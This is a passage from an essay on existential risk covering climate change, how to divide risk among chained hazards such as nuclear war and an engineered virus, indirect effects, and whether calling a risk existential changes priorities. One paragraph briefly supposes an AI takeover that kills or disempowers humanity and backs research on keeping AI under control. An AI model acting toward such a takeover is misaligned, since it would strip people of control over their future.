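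A permanently hotter world might also limit what humanity could achieve, even if humanity survived. The interviewer suggested that if the Earth could support only a billion people, there might be too few researchers and factories for further progress. Ord doubted this, partly because survivors would keep much of what we know. But he accepted that if climate change halved humanity's chance of reaching its potential, it would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe.

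### Dividing the blame

Different hazards' contributions to existential risk can't simply be added together. In Harth's chain, suppose nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of causing a partial collapse, after which the extremists have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If they can't succeed without a collapse, the risk from the whole chain is 0.1 percent.

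Preventing nuclear war would remove all of that 0.1 percent, and so would stopping the extremists from making a virus. If we measure each hazard's contribution by how much risk would disappear without it, nuclear war and the virus each contribute 100 percent of the risk, for a total of 200 percent. A chart that divides the risk into shares therefore can't use this measure.

It causes no trouble for someone choosing between projects, who only needs to know how much each would change the total. Halving either the chance of nuclear war or the extremists' chance of success lowers the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and halving both lowers it to 0.025 percent. The second project achieves less once the first is complete, so a government should compare whole plans rather than just add up the benefits of separate projects.

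Looking at the change in total risk also takes into account any harm a project does. A commenter on Harth's essay objected that a climate policy might slow economic growth and leave societies less able to cope with whatever happens. Harth agreed, and thought this was another reason to look at the total. Suppose a policy lowers the direct risk from climate change by 1 in 100,000 but raises other risks by 2 in 100,000. Someone who studies only "existential risk from climate change" would correctly report that the policy reduces it, but would miss that the policy raises total risk. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues warn that it might backfire badly if something interrupted it.

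The same commenter defended the study of direct effects, arguing that science works by isolating factors. Harth replied that we can study one effect at a time, as long as we don't then ignore the others. The commenter answered that nobody can trace effects more than 50 years ahead without ignoring some of them.

This is a serious objection. We could show that a landslide wave fades with distance, but nobody can show how a ruined port would affect a treaty on AI 30 years later. Stories about indirect effects are also easy to invent, so almost anyone could claim that their favourite cause reduces existential risk. But leaving out indirect effects means assuming that they cancel out or are too small to matter, which is plainly a bad guess for a great-power war. A sensible compromise is to study direct effects first, add only indirect effects with a specific mechanism and a roughly known size,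 and admit that the rest are unknown.

### Whether the label changes what people should do

Some people think analysts spend far too much time deciding whether a risk is *actually* existential. They argue that if deciding takes years of research, the risk must be terrible either way, and humanity already does too little about terrible risks. *Extinction of the human species* supports part of this argument. According to the paper, it is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause extinction, but their likelihood and the harm they would do are strong reasons to prevent them anyway. Avoiding them would also leave civilisation with more resources and better able to coordinate when a threat that could cause extinction appears.

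The argument works well for AI takeover. An AI system might kill everyone, or it might keep people alive but powerless. Research on keeping AI under control would help prevent both, so it would be strange to put much less effort into that research after learning that people would probably survive a takeover.

It works less well when two projects compete for the same money. If a nuclear war kills 4 billion people and civilisation is certain to recover, the loss is roughly those 4 billion lives. If there is a 1 percent chance that civilisation never recovers, and we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss rises by up to 100 trillion lives, 25,000 times the original figure. Someone who counts future lives should therefore care a great deal whether that chance is 0 or 1 percent, and might move money from another cause if it is 1 percent. For someone who counts only people alive now,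 even a 1 percent chance of extinction after the war adds just 40 million expected deaths to the 4 billion.

Whether survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild can also affect which defences to fund. If survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild anyway, it makes sense to put most of the money into preventing the war and feeding people afterwards. If they might not, seed stores, instructions for restarting industry and well-supplied refuges become much more valuable, because every later generation could depend on them.
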